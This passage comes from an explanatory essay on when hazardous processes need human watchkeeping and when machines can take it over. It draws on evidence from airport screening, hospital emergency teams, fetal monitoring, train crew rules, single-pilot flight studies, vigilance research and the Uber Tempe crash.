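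None of this gives a good estimate of p when real demands are rare, but the owner can plant faults to estimate it. Many airports test baggage screeners by projecting stored images of bombs, guns and knives onto the X-ray images of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compares screeners' results on these planted images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. It covers 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years, and about 1,200 covert tests, in which the screeners caught 79 per cent of the real items. Performance on the planted images predicted performance on real items. A screener who was one standard deviation better than average on the planted images had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of catching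 a real item than an average screener.

But planted faults can be too easy. Buser and colleagues cite earlier work in which screeners thought about a third of images with planted faults looked unrealistic. The average detection rate at their airport rose over the four years, but they could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from screeners recognising the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the test also became worse at distinguishing between them. Reaching the usual minimum standard of reliability took 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

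Planting faults also makes them more common, and people miss more of what they rarely see. The airport planted threats in 2.9 per cent of bags, while real threats turn up in well under 1 per cent, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a laboratory version of baggage screening in which the miss rate rose fourfold when targets went from half of all bags to one in a hundred, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists similar findings for radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. An owner who plants a fault every week will therefore probably measure a higher p than he would if the operator saw only a real fault every two years. If he then stops planting them, her performance will probably fall.

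A reactor is also harder to test this way than a baggage scanner. An airport screener who presses the button learns at once that the threat was fake and checks the bag again without it. A reactor operator who sees false temperature readings can't see the true ones, and may dump a good batch before anyone stops her. The owner would need to end the test as soon as she reaches for the valve.

He can test the machine much faster by feeding it recorded or invented readings. For a safeguard like this, engineers usually quote the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails to act when needed, or 1 − p. By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure give an upper limit of 1 per cent on this probability. That assumes the tests are independent, and 300 replays of one cooling failure at slightly different temperatures are closer to a single test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in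 *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined this assumption for the protection system of a nuclear power plant. They concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an undesirably high probability of failure on demand may still be very likely to pass a long series of tests.

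For faults too dangerous to plant, such as a full runaway, the owner can use a simulator. He can measure whether the operator notices and how long she takes, and repeat the same emergency with each member of staff. But she will be expecting trouble, which again raises p. A simulator also contains only the faults and chemistry that its builders know about. One built from what people at the Louisville plant knew about its sugar in 2024 would have trained the operators for a milder event than the one that killed two people.

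Waymo similarly holds, in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), that neither simulation nor actual driving alone can provide enough information to decide confidently that a car is ready. The company checks the assumptions in its simulations by driving on a closed course. For a reactor, laboratory tests of the chemicals can do some of this checking.

Together, these sources can give an estimate of d(1 − q)p in months instead of decades. Maintenance records give d, planted faults and simulators give p, and tests of the other safeguards give q. Estimating q needs the most care, because the need for the watch falls by a factor of ten if q is 0.99 instead of 0.9. By comparison, a test with 100 planted faults would leave p uncertain between about 0.71 and 0.87, which hardly matters. It is also easy to overestimate q by treating safeguards as independent when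 one event, such as a power cut, would disable several. Process engineers have a standard method for making this calculation layer by layer, described later.

### Who has to prove it

If the owner still doesn't know after all this whether the reactor needs watching, what happens next depends on who has the burden of proof.

There is a good argument for requiring anyone who wants to run a hazardous process without a watch to show that the watch isn't needed. If the owner has to pay for a watch only after somebody has shown that it is needed, the process runs without one as long as the record is quiet. When that is the wrong decision, the result is an explosion that mostly harms workers and neighbours. Keeping an unnecessary watch costs the owner wages and some good batches. He also saves money by ending the watch, which gives him a reason to find a quiet record reassuring.

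If the owner had to prove a watch unnecessary before removing it, no trial could meet that burden. Showing at the 95 per cent level that fewer than one explosion in 1,000 years would get past the other safeguards would take 3,000 reactor-years without one. Such a rule would keep every watch for ever, along with its false interventions, some of which carry risks of their own, such as emptying a vessel of hot, reactive material in a hurry.

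The burden becomes reasonable if the owner can meet it with engineering evidence. He might show by experiment that the relief valve can vent the worst runaway reaction the ingredients could produce, or change the process so that it can't run away. A few years without an incident shouldn't be enough. The person who proposes the machine must also show how much it catches and how often it intervenes unnecessarily. That is easier, because tests and a period of parallel running can measure both without waiting for a disaster.

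How strong the evidence of need must be also depends on what the watch costs. With the figures in the table, the human watch pays for itself only if more than one demand every 14 or 15 years would get past the other safeguards. The machine with one false intervention a year pays for itself at one every 40 years. The rate for this reactor, one every 20 years, lies between the two, so an owner who won't automate the watch until a human watch has been shown to pay for itself will turn down a machine worth having.

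## What happened when human watchkeeping was tested or withdrawn?

Medicine is the best place to start because hospitals can come closer than process plants to a controlled experiment on watchkeeping. Nobody would let an owner leave randomly chosen reactors unwatched to see how many exploded. In hospitals, patients deteriorate often enough for researchers to count the bad outcomes, and doctors regularly test practices in randomised trials. However, a ward differs from a process plant in most other ways. Regulators of ships, trains and aircraft have faced similar questions with much thinner evidence.

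### Emergency teams on hospital wards

Many patients who die or whose hearts stop on a general ward had abnormal vital signs beforehand that staff did not recognise or did not act on. Medical emergency teams are an attempt to fix this. The hospital sets limits for measurements such as pulse and breathing rate. Staff who find a patient outside the limits call the team, which aims to reach the bedside and intervene before the patient's heart stops. Nurses still observe patients and decide whether to call, but much of the assessment is built into the limits.

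The first trial to test such teams across many hospitals was MERIT, which Hillman, Chen and Cretikos (2005) reported in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*. The researchers randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals, 12 to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as usual. They collected data for two months, gave the 12 hospitals introducing teams four months to train staff, and then ran the teams for six months. According to *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, the other hospitals agreed to keep their cardiac arrest teams unchanged, and nobody publicised the study there. The researchers counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

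Hospitals without teams had 5.86 of these events per 1,000 patients, and hospitals with teams had 5.31. *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes of in-hospital patients?*, a journal summary of the trial, reports that these included 1.64 cardiac arrests per 1,000 patients without teams and 1.31 with them, and 1.18 unexpected deaths without teams and 1.06 with them. All these differences favour the teams but are small enough to be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the combined outcome ran from about 2.4 fewer events per 1,000 patients with teams to 1.9 more, so the teams might have prevented two-fifths of the events, or the hospitals with teams might have had a third more.

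That is a wide range for a study in which the hospitals admitted 741,744 patients (Chen, Bellomo and colleagues, 2008, *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*). The range is wide because the researchers had to randomise hospitals, since a team serves a whole hospital. There were only 23 hospitals and they differed a lot, so chance could easily put more of the better ones on one side. Adding more hospitals would have narrowed the range more than adding patients at the same hospitals.

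The teams also had few opportunities to help. MERIT recorded 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery*, a study of one hospital that found lower long-term mortality with a team, reports 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients. The comparison isn't quite fair, because patients recovering from major surgery are more likely to deteriorate than the average patient. But that hospital had also spent 12 months preparing its staff, three times as long as the hospitals in MERIT. The MERIT hospitals with teams still had 5.3 serious events per 1,000, and with so few calls, their staff don't seem to have called early and often.

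Like the overloaded reactor operator, the teams probably caught only a small share of the cases they might have, so the result may reflect how the hospitals ran the system more than how many patients were in danger. The trial also never removed human watchkeeping, since nurses took patients' pulses in both groups and both had a cardiac arrest team. In 2005 a hospital manager could reasonably have taken MERIT as a reason not to pay for an emergency team with four months' training, but not as a reason to stop observing patients.

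The overall result doesn't show what to automate either. If nurses were missing the signs, a bedside monitor that raised an alarm might help. If they saw the signs but hesitated to call, an alarm would give them no new information, and a device that called the team itself would work better. To choose between the two, somebody would have to review the cases in which nobody called and find out why.

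Later evidence is more favourable to the teams, but it is weaker because it is observational. Tobin and Santamaria (2012), in *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality*, used administrative records from hospitals in a large Australian metropolitan network. They adjusted for the year, the patients' ages, their other illnesses and several other factors, and found lower mortality after the teams had been in service for two years. Staff may need time to learn to call the teams, or hospitals with an established team may have improved in other ways that administrative records don't capture. A six-month randomised trial and a two-year observational study can disagree for either reason, and an owner planning a short trial of a reactor watch should expect the same problem.

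### Continuous monitoring in labour

According to FIGO (2024), the international federation of obstetricians and gynaecologists, listening to the baby's heart during labour became routine in many countries in the nineteenth century. A midwife listens at intervals with a simple stethoscope or a hand-held ultrasound device. Continuous electronic monitors appeared in the 1950s and early 1960s, and the type now in use, the cardiotocograph, went on sale in the late 1960s. It records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions on one trace. Staff read the trace for signs that the baby is short of oxygen. If they find any, they may do further tests or deliver the baby quickly, often by caesarean.

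The monitor took over the observing, and people still did the rest. They had been listening for most of a century by then, so the order appears to have been human-first. That experience had not established how many babies listening saved, however, and it couldn't show whether listening continuously would save more. Hospitals widely adopted the monitor before randomised trials had tested it.

The trials eventually enrolled more than 37,000 women. Nearly all the trials compared continuous monitoring with listening at intervals. Babies on the continuous monitor had about half as many seizures after birth. There was no clear difference in deaths or cerebral palsy, a lasting movement disorder that doctors had hoped the monitor would help prevent. Women on the monitor were more likely to have caesareans.

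The fall in seizures suggests that the monitor caught some babies in trouble whom a midwife listening at intervals would have missed. It is much less certain that catching them prevented lasting harm. Deaths in labour are rare, and few of the trials followed children long enough to diagnose cerebral palsy, so the trials could have missed a modest effect in either direction. The extra caesareans are easier to measure because operations are common. Some were presumably false interventions, prompted by an alarming trace when the baby was well, but nobody can tell from a trial which ones. Parents could choose differently from the same figures, depending on whether they care more about avoiding a seizure or avoiding surgery.

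Adding more equipment did not clearly solve this. AusDoc's *Intermittent auscultation ‘best’ for fetal monitoring in labour*, a news report, describes an analysis by UK researchers of 33 studies with more than 118,000 patients. The analysis covered listening at intervals, the ordinary monitor, computerised monitoring, and the monitor combined with tests of blood from the baby's scalp. Listening at intervals often did better than the more sophisticated methods, and the researchers recommended it. Their method, network meta-analysis, can estimate how two methods compare even when no trial has compared them directly, by using trials that compared each of them with other methods. Such estimates depend on the trials having enrolled similar women. Other trials tested a short recording, usually of 20 minutes, made when a woman without risk factors arrives on the labour ward. In those trials, the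 recording had no clear benefit and may have led to more caesareans.

Nearly all these trials compared one way of monitoring the baby with another, so they can't show whether labour without any monitoring would be more dangerous. They concern how often to observe, and what happens when a machine produces far more observations that people still have to interpret. For women at low risk, the results are a fair argument for keeping human monitoring and declining the machine. That argument assumes the midwife listens as often as she should, which is easier to arrange in a trial than on a busy ward.

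A longer period of human listening before automation would not have revealed that continuous monitoring leads to more operations. Trials comparing the two methods would have required the machine, even in the 1960s, and hospitals did not make that comparison before the monitor became routine.

### A lookout at sea and a second person on the train

The international code on watchkeeping at sea, as published by the US Coast Guard's National Maritime Center, requires a look-out who can give the task full attention and has no duties that would interfere with it. The officer in charge of the watch may be the only look-out in daylight, under certain conditions. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) strongly advised ships against relying on the officer alone in darkness, after a container ship and its cargo were lost in an accident in UK waters that also caused oil pollution.

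The need for a second look-out reasonably depends on the light, because an officer alone on the bridge can see more by day and is less likely to fall asleep. But one wreck is weak evidence about a second look-out, because it can't show how many times a lone officer kept a safe watch at night or whether a second person would have prevented the accident.

The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has argued over evidence of this kind for more than a decade. Crews on American trains shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, an engineer and a conductor. The engineer drives, while the conductor manages the cars, talks to dispatchers, deals with mechanical trouble and watches for the engineer's mistakes. Some railroads now run trains with the engineer alone. The Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*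 (2026), which includes a long dissent, describes how the FRA changed its position.

In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. An oil train later hit a derailed grain train in Casselton, North Dakota, where crew members worked to stop the fire from spreading. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed requiring two-person crews on most trains. It relied largely on these two accidents and six research reports, and conceded that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe.

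Neither accident is a clean test of a second crew member's value. Canadian investigators could not conclude that having only one crew member contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. At Casselton, a train with a crew of two and another with a crew of three still collided. The crew there helped by responding afterwards, which is different from noticing danger in time.

In 2019 the FRA withdrew the proposal. It said that its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe, and that a rule would hinder automation. It also tried to stop states from setting their own minimum crew sizes. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the FRA had not addressed the safety concerns that most commenters had raised.

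The agency started again in 2022, and in April 2024 it published *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, which requires two crew members by default. Smaller railroads that had already run one-person trains for at least two years may continue, and may start new ones that carry no hazardous materials, if they notify the agency and adopt certain safety rules. The largest railroads need the FRA's approval to run one-person trains. They must submit a risk assessment showing that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two and, if approved, report safety data every year.

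The FRA still did not have the statistics it had lacked in 2016. It pointed instead to longer trains, some nearly three miles long, and to a rise of more than 40 per cent between 2013 and 2022 in the rate of accidents caused by human factors. It also cited research on how crew members work together, and many first-hand accounts of close calls. A former engineer described sounding his horn and bell at a small child on the track, without effect. His conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to give the child a visual warning, and the engineer credited him with saving the child's life.

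Judge Branch objected in dissent that the agency had not connected the rise in accidents to crew size, or named a single accident that happened because a train had one crew member instead of two. Both points are correct as far as they go. The large railroads run all their main-line trains with at least two people, so the accident rate that worried the FRA came mostly from an industry that already had the second person on board. That rate can't show what removing the second person would do, though it may be a reason to worry about making the trains harder to run.

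The story of the child is better evidence, because another person succeeded after the horn and the bell had failed, which is an additional catch or something very like one. But a collection of such stories doesn't show how often a second person makes a catch, and it leaves out any times when the second person distracted the engineer.

Nobody had collected the records that could have helped. The FRA's accident form recorded how many crew members were on the train, but not how many were in the controlling cab. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, recommended that the FRA add the second number and use the data to evaluate its rules on crew size. The railroads later argued that the FRA should have gathered such data before regulating. Even with a better form, one-person crews would have been hard to compare with larger ones, because one-person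 trains run mostly on smaller railroads, whose trains and routes differ from those of large railroads.

With so little evidence, the outcome depended on whether the FRA needed data to justify its rule. The railroads argued that it did, because the law lets the FRA regulate only "as necessary" and a rule without supporting data could not be necessary. On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one. It held that the phrase lets the agency judge when to act, provided that it acts reasonably, and quoted an earlier decision that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee". In September, industry groups asked the full court to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*).

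A court that calls a rule "necessary" in this sense has found only that the agency had good enough reasons to be cautious, not that the risk would be unacceptably high without a second crew member. The Ninth Circuit had earlier refused to accept the same lack of data as grounds for allowing one-person crews everywhere and overriding the states. So both courts, for different legal reasons, let the uncertainty count against removing the second person.

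The costs are disputed too. In 2016 the FRA estimated that its proposal could cost up to $27.7 million over ten years, including the wages of extra crew. For the 2024 rule it estimated $6.6 million, leaving out those wages because the large railroads already employed two people per train. Leaving them out is reasonable as long as the railroads would employ both people without the rule, but they were contesting it because they wanted the option of running trains with one person.

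None of this evidence separates the watching from the rest of the conductor's job. Taking the conductor off a train removes someone who might notice a missed signal, but also someone who can set a hand brake or help clear a blocked crossing for an ambulance. Machines can do some of the watching. Positive Train Control, an automatic system that US railroads have had to install, can prevent some collisions and stop a train from speeding or running through a wrongly set switch. An alerter sounds an alarm if the engineer does nothing for a while, and eventually applies the brakes. The FRA identified eight safety functions of a conductor that Positive Train Control does not perform. A railroad could use that list to work out which parts of the job it might automate and which still need a person, though not necessarily in the cab. The current accident record supports keeping the second person for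 now more than it supports any particular machine.

### One pilot at the controls

European rules require two pilots on all jet airliners. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep while the other flies during the cruise on long flights. Before anyone made this change, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether it could be as safe as having both pilots in the cockpit.

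*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines the results of a literature review, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of pilots and two experiments in realistic flight simulators. In the researchers' version of the concept, the resting pilot is away for 150 minutes. They then asked what the missing pilot would normally have contributed in about two dozen situations, from a fuel leak to a sick passenger.

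*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the fatigue experiment, which used an Airbus A320 simulator. Four-fifths of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone. Pilots were bored, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Bainbridge's doubts about people watching a quiet display would apply doubly here, because the pilot at the controls is monitoring an autopilot with no one checking on the pilot.

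When the researchers simulated an engine fire, however, crews who had just cut short a rest period handled it as well as crews who had not been resting. This result offers limited reassurance because few pilots took part and the fire started after the sleeping pilot had woken and returned to the cockpit. The test therefore couldn't measure how one pilot handles an emergency alone before the other returns. Studies also suggest that people's thinking can be impaired for up to 35 minutes after they wake.

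The other experiment, in an Airbus A350 simulator, covered normal flight and failures. During a medical emergency in the cabin, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot came back and they worked through the decision together. With the usual two pilots in the cockpit, the second might have caught it at once. One error in a simulator is not enough to estimate how often this would happen, but it shows the kind of mistake cross-checking is meant to catch. Almost all the participants said they missed having that check. In the same experiment, pilots who woke their colleague early in a developing medical emergency had a lower workload than those who waited, which suggests that part of the risk lies in the procedure and in when pilots ask for help.

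The second pilot also watches the first for signs of illness. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which pilots simulated a subtle loss of capacity. The other pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. This gives engineers a human baseline for a machine to match. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could measure every form of incapacity, and judged the available sensors less accurate than a co-pilot, who can see a colleague sweating or making illogical inputs and can ask what is wrong. Visits from the cabin crew every 15 minutes or so would help with drowsiness but could come too late, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew.

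The researchers concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equal level of safety with one pilot at the controls, mainly because of undetected incapacity, the lack of cross-checking and the effects of waking from sleep. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA will need more research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead. The conclusion takes the present cockpit as its reference. The researchers also reached it without details of some of the systems meant to compensate for the missing pilot, which the manufacturers were unwilling to share.

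IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, quoted the finding in a paper to the assembly of the UN's aviation agency. The federation, whose members' jobs depend partly on the issue, also argued that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. The research supports the narrower claim that nobody has yet shown a cockpit with one pilot to be as safe as a cockpit with two. It doesn't rule out that a better single-pilot cockpit could be as safe.

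Airlines already leave one pilot alone for short periods. Under EASA's guidance, a pilot may take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, followed by 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies. So the regulator accepts short periods without an alert second pilot, but not periods of two and a half hours. Records from those rests might help show how often a pilot flying alone makes a mistake that a colleague would have caught. They would still be of little use for judging the longer absence, because fatigue and boredom build up with time, and Rutten and colleagues found no good evidence on how pilots perform when alone in the cockpit for an extended period.

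## When is it wrong to wait for a human trial?

During a human trial, the owner uses the operator's record to judge whether the reactor needs watching, and he also relies on her to prevent an explosion. If her record turns out to be poor evidence, he can use recordings and simulators instead, but those won't stop a runaway reaction. If the reaction is too fast for her or she doesn't notice it, the trial leaves the plant unprotected, which is hard to justify if a machine could have protected it from the start.

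### Emergencies that are too fast

The operator has to notice the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and act, all between the first sign of trouble and the point when it is too late to help. Suppose she needs 20 seconds to notice that the cooling has failed, 60 to work out what the readings mean and decide to dump the batch, and 30 to reach the valve and open it, for a total of 110 seconds. If dumping the batch no longer works after 45 seconds, she will be only 25 seconds into her diagnosis when it becomes too late.

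The owner can speed her up with an alarm, which might cut the time she takes to notice the problem to almost nothing, and a motorised valve with a button beside her, which might cut the last 30 seconds to one. She would still need about 61 seconds. To get below 45 seconds, he has to shorten the diagnosis, for example by telling her to press the button whenever the alarm sounds. But then the engineer who set the alarm has already made the diagnosis, and the operator adds little except delay. The owner could also change the process so that the reaction develops more slowly.

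If he runs the trial without any of these changes, she will catch no additional problems however long it lasts, and he will learn very little about the need until the reactor explodes. Running the machine in parallel, with it only keeping a log, would give better evidence because he could see when it would have acted, but it wouldn't stop an explosion either.

An operator who averages 110 seconds to respond might occasionally react in 40, and the time available varies too. The owner should therefore estimate how often the operator would respond in time, instead of comparing two averages. Many emergencies also leave much more time than this one. People at T2 had about ten minutes, and people at Louisville in 2024 had about 18, which was enough time to leave the building. So speed rules out a human trial for some reactors but not others, and the owner has to work out from the chemistry whether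 it does for his. Nuclear regulators have turned this comparison into formal rules, which a later section describes.

The F-16 fighter has an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) for emergencies that are too fast for its pilot. The system combines satellite positioning with digital terrain maps, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system flies it clear without waiting for the pilot, although Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. The system sensed an imminent crash and rolled the aircraft upright. The unconscious pilot would have done nothing, so this case doesn't require the usual guess about what a person would have done if the machine had not acted.

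*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory helped develop the system, and a count of saves doesn't include the times an aircraft pulled up unnecessarily. Even so, saving 12 pilots is a strong record for a safeguard that acts only at the last moment.

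The Air Force did not need a human trial to learn that F-16s needed this protection. Before it was automated, pilots were responsible for avoiding the ground, and accident records showed how often they failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports an Air Force estimate that flying a working aircraft into the ground caused 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities and 26 per cent of aircraft losses.

The Air Force also did not rush. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, describes nearly three decades of research, with flight tests on an F-16 starting in 2009. One series of tests produced about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, or roughly 11 an hour. The system has saved about 11 aircraft in all its years of service.

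In 2001, before the automatic pull-up system was ready, a test pilot, Major Aaron George, and a photographer, Judson Brohmer, died when their jet flew into the ground. Air Force Reserve Command reports that their jet didn't have the system, and that a later commander of George's squadron said it could have saved them. Their deaths suggest the system could save lives, but they don't show that insisting on a human trial caused harm, because the flight tests of 2009 were still eight years away.

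### Watchers who stop noticing

An operator may have plenty of time and still miss the event. During the Second World War, observers on British aircraft watched radar screens for German submarines on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more and more submarines as a patrol went on. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

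Mackworth (1948) had participants watch a clock-like device for two hours. Its hand moved in regular steps, and they reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent within the first half-hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research. Psychologists have since found the same decline in many other tasks, and in most of them it is complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

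However, in some experiments people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline in detection, although they missed signals throughout. Long practice can also make detection so automatic that it holds steady.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, also reports that the decline in Mackworth's participants was reduced or removed by a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance. Urging them to pay special attention had no effect. An owner can therefore help a tired operator by rotating staff, but not by reminding her how important the job is.

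Psychologists still disagree about why people detect fewer signals as time goes on. People may become worse at telling a signal from its background, or more reluctant to report a signal they aren't sure of. Two papers published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions about which it was. People may also stop looking for a while. The explanation matters to the owner because promising not to blame an operator for a wasted batch could reduce her reluctance, but it wouldn't help if she had stopped looking at the screen.

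People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, people did the same task with either 16 targets or two in each block of just under two minutes. Those with frequent targets improved with practice and missed about 17 per cent by the end, while those with rare targets went from missing 40 per cent to missing 76 per cent. The figures for rare targets are rough because each block had only two.

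Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested the effect of rarity without making people wait for something brief. Participants looked at still images, somewhat like X-rays of baggage, for as long as they wanted and said whether each contained a target. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images had one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and his co-workers suggested that after many correct answers of "no target", people start giving up each search too soon.

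Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suggested instead that people often did see the target, but only after they had pressed the "absent" key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and fruit, and let half of them correct their previous answer by pressing another key. Those who couldn't correct themselves missed 10 per cent of targets when targets were common and 31 per cent when only one image in fifty had one. Those who could correct themselves missed 4 and 10 per cent, and the differences between their miss rates were small enough to be due to chance.

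This objection has some force for the reactor, because the readings stay on the operator's screen and she can change her mind while there is still time to act. Slips of the finger are a less convincing explanation for radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, according to Fleck and Mitroff. They also cite a study that found no significant effect of rarity on radiologists' accuracy.

Six years later, a test in a working hospital did find one. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests, and they missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 X-rays in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 per cent. All six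 found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. Evans and her co-authors acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. But the radiologists did worse in the clinic, where one would expect them to try harder because the patients seemed real.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people are much less willing to say they see one, but are not consistently worse at telling a target from something harmless. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that some studies with weak results were never published. The effect was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. An operator gets something like that feedback, because whenever a batch ends without incident, she learns that she had nothing to report. This seems to conflict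 with Mackworth's finding that feedback helps, so an owner can't assume that it will.

Not every study finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports none even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. A target in one image out of a hundred is also far more common than a cooling failure in a reactor. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent.

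None of these figures gives the operator's catch rate directly. The double step on Mackworth's clock is over in a moment, but when a water valve sticks shut, the temperature keeps climbing until somebody notices. Inattention would therefore usually make her notice the failure late before it made her miss it altogether. That can be just as bad, because a response that fits comfortably into the available time if she notices in 20 seconds may not fit if she takes ten minutes.

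### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo driven by Uber's own experimental software, with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

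The software detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, so it relied on the operator to intervene. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

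The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A person can do very little in 1.2 seconds, but she wouldn't have had to wait for the software to recognise the danger. The human watch therefore failed because the operator was inattentive, not because people are too slow for the job. The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, less than the half-hour in Mackworth's experiments, and she had looked away for long periods throughout the trip. The NTSB describes such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works.

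The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two operators to one. It relied on that operator as a safeguard but rarely reviewed the recordings from the camera pointing at the operator, which would have been an easy way to measure how reliably its operators watched the road.

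The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched these off while its own software was driving. The NTSB found that doing so without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber made them available during tests, went back to two operators, and began monitoring the operators' attention as they drove.

Human monitoring can work better than this in a similar car. The rough estimate given earlier is that Waymo's operators prevented 59 per cent of the contacts that would otherwise have happened in 2019. Uber's arrangement in Tempe was reasonable only if the company knew its operators were doing about as well, but it had not checked.

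Supporters of the human-first order can also cite Tempe, because it shows that early automation can cause accidents. According to Fortune (2019), investigators found that the software Uber put on public roads was not designed to account for jaywalkers. But the function Uber automated too early was driving, which is a control function, and it left the oversight to a person. Automating the oversight from the start would have meant keeping an independent emergency brake working, which did not require trusting the new driving software.

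Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber's engineers had already studied this crash, so the company's claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians. But Uber, like Waymo, could use a recording to judge a safeguard without putting anyone at risk again. An owner who can show this way that a safeguard is needed doesn't need people to perform the function first, so this reply supports requiring evidence but not requiring a human trial.

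### Accidents during the wait

The risk of waiting depends on how the operator compares with the machine the owner could have used instead. Suppose he can already buy the machine from the earlier example, which stops 60 per cent of the dangerous failures that would get past the other safeguards. He runs a five-year human trial first, and the overloaded operator stops only 10 per cent. If one such failure occurs every 20 years, the delay adds roughly a one in eight chance of an explosion. Across 40 plants running the same trial, that would mean about five explosions that the machine would have prevented. With the good operator, who stops 80 per cent, the reactor is safer during the trial than with the machine.

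American railroads are the usual example of a wait that led to deaths. In August 1969, two Penn Central commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43. The NTSB then recommended automatic train control, according to *Toll of railroads' speed control lag*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. The modern version is Positive Train Control, and NTSB (2019) describes Darien as the first accident it investigated that such technology would have prevented.

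NTSB (2021) lists 154 preventable accidents, the last of which happened in Carey, Ohio, in 2019. The accidents killed 305 people and injured 6,883, according to the magazine *Trains*. Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* adds that the NTSB issued 82 safety recommendations in response.

That averages about three accidents and six deaths a year. The railroads already had people watching for signals and speed limits, so they were in effect running a long human trial. At that rate, the NTSB would have had about 30 accidents to study within ten years of Darien, enough to judge how often crews failed in ways that a machine could prevent. The next 120 accidents added much less to the evidence than the first 30.

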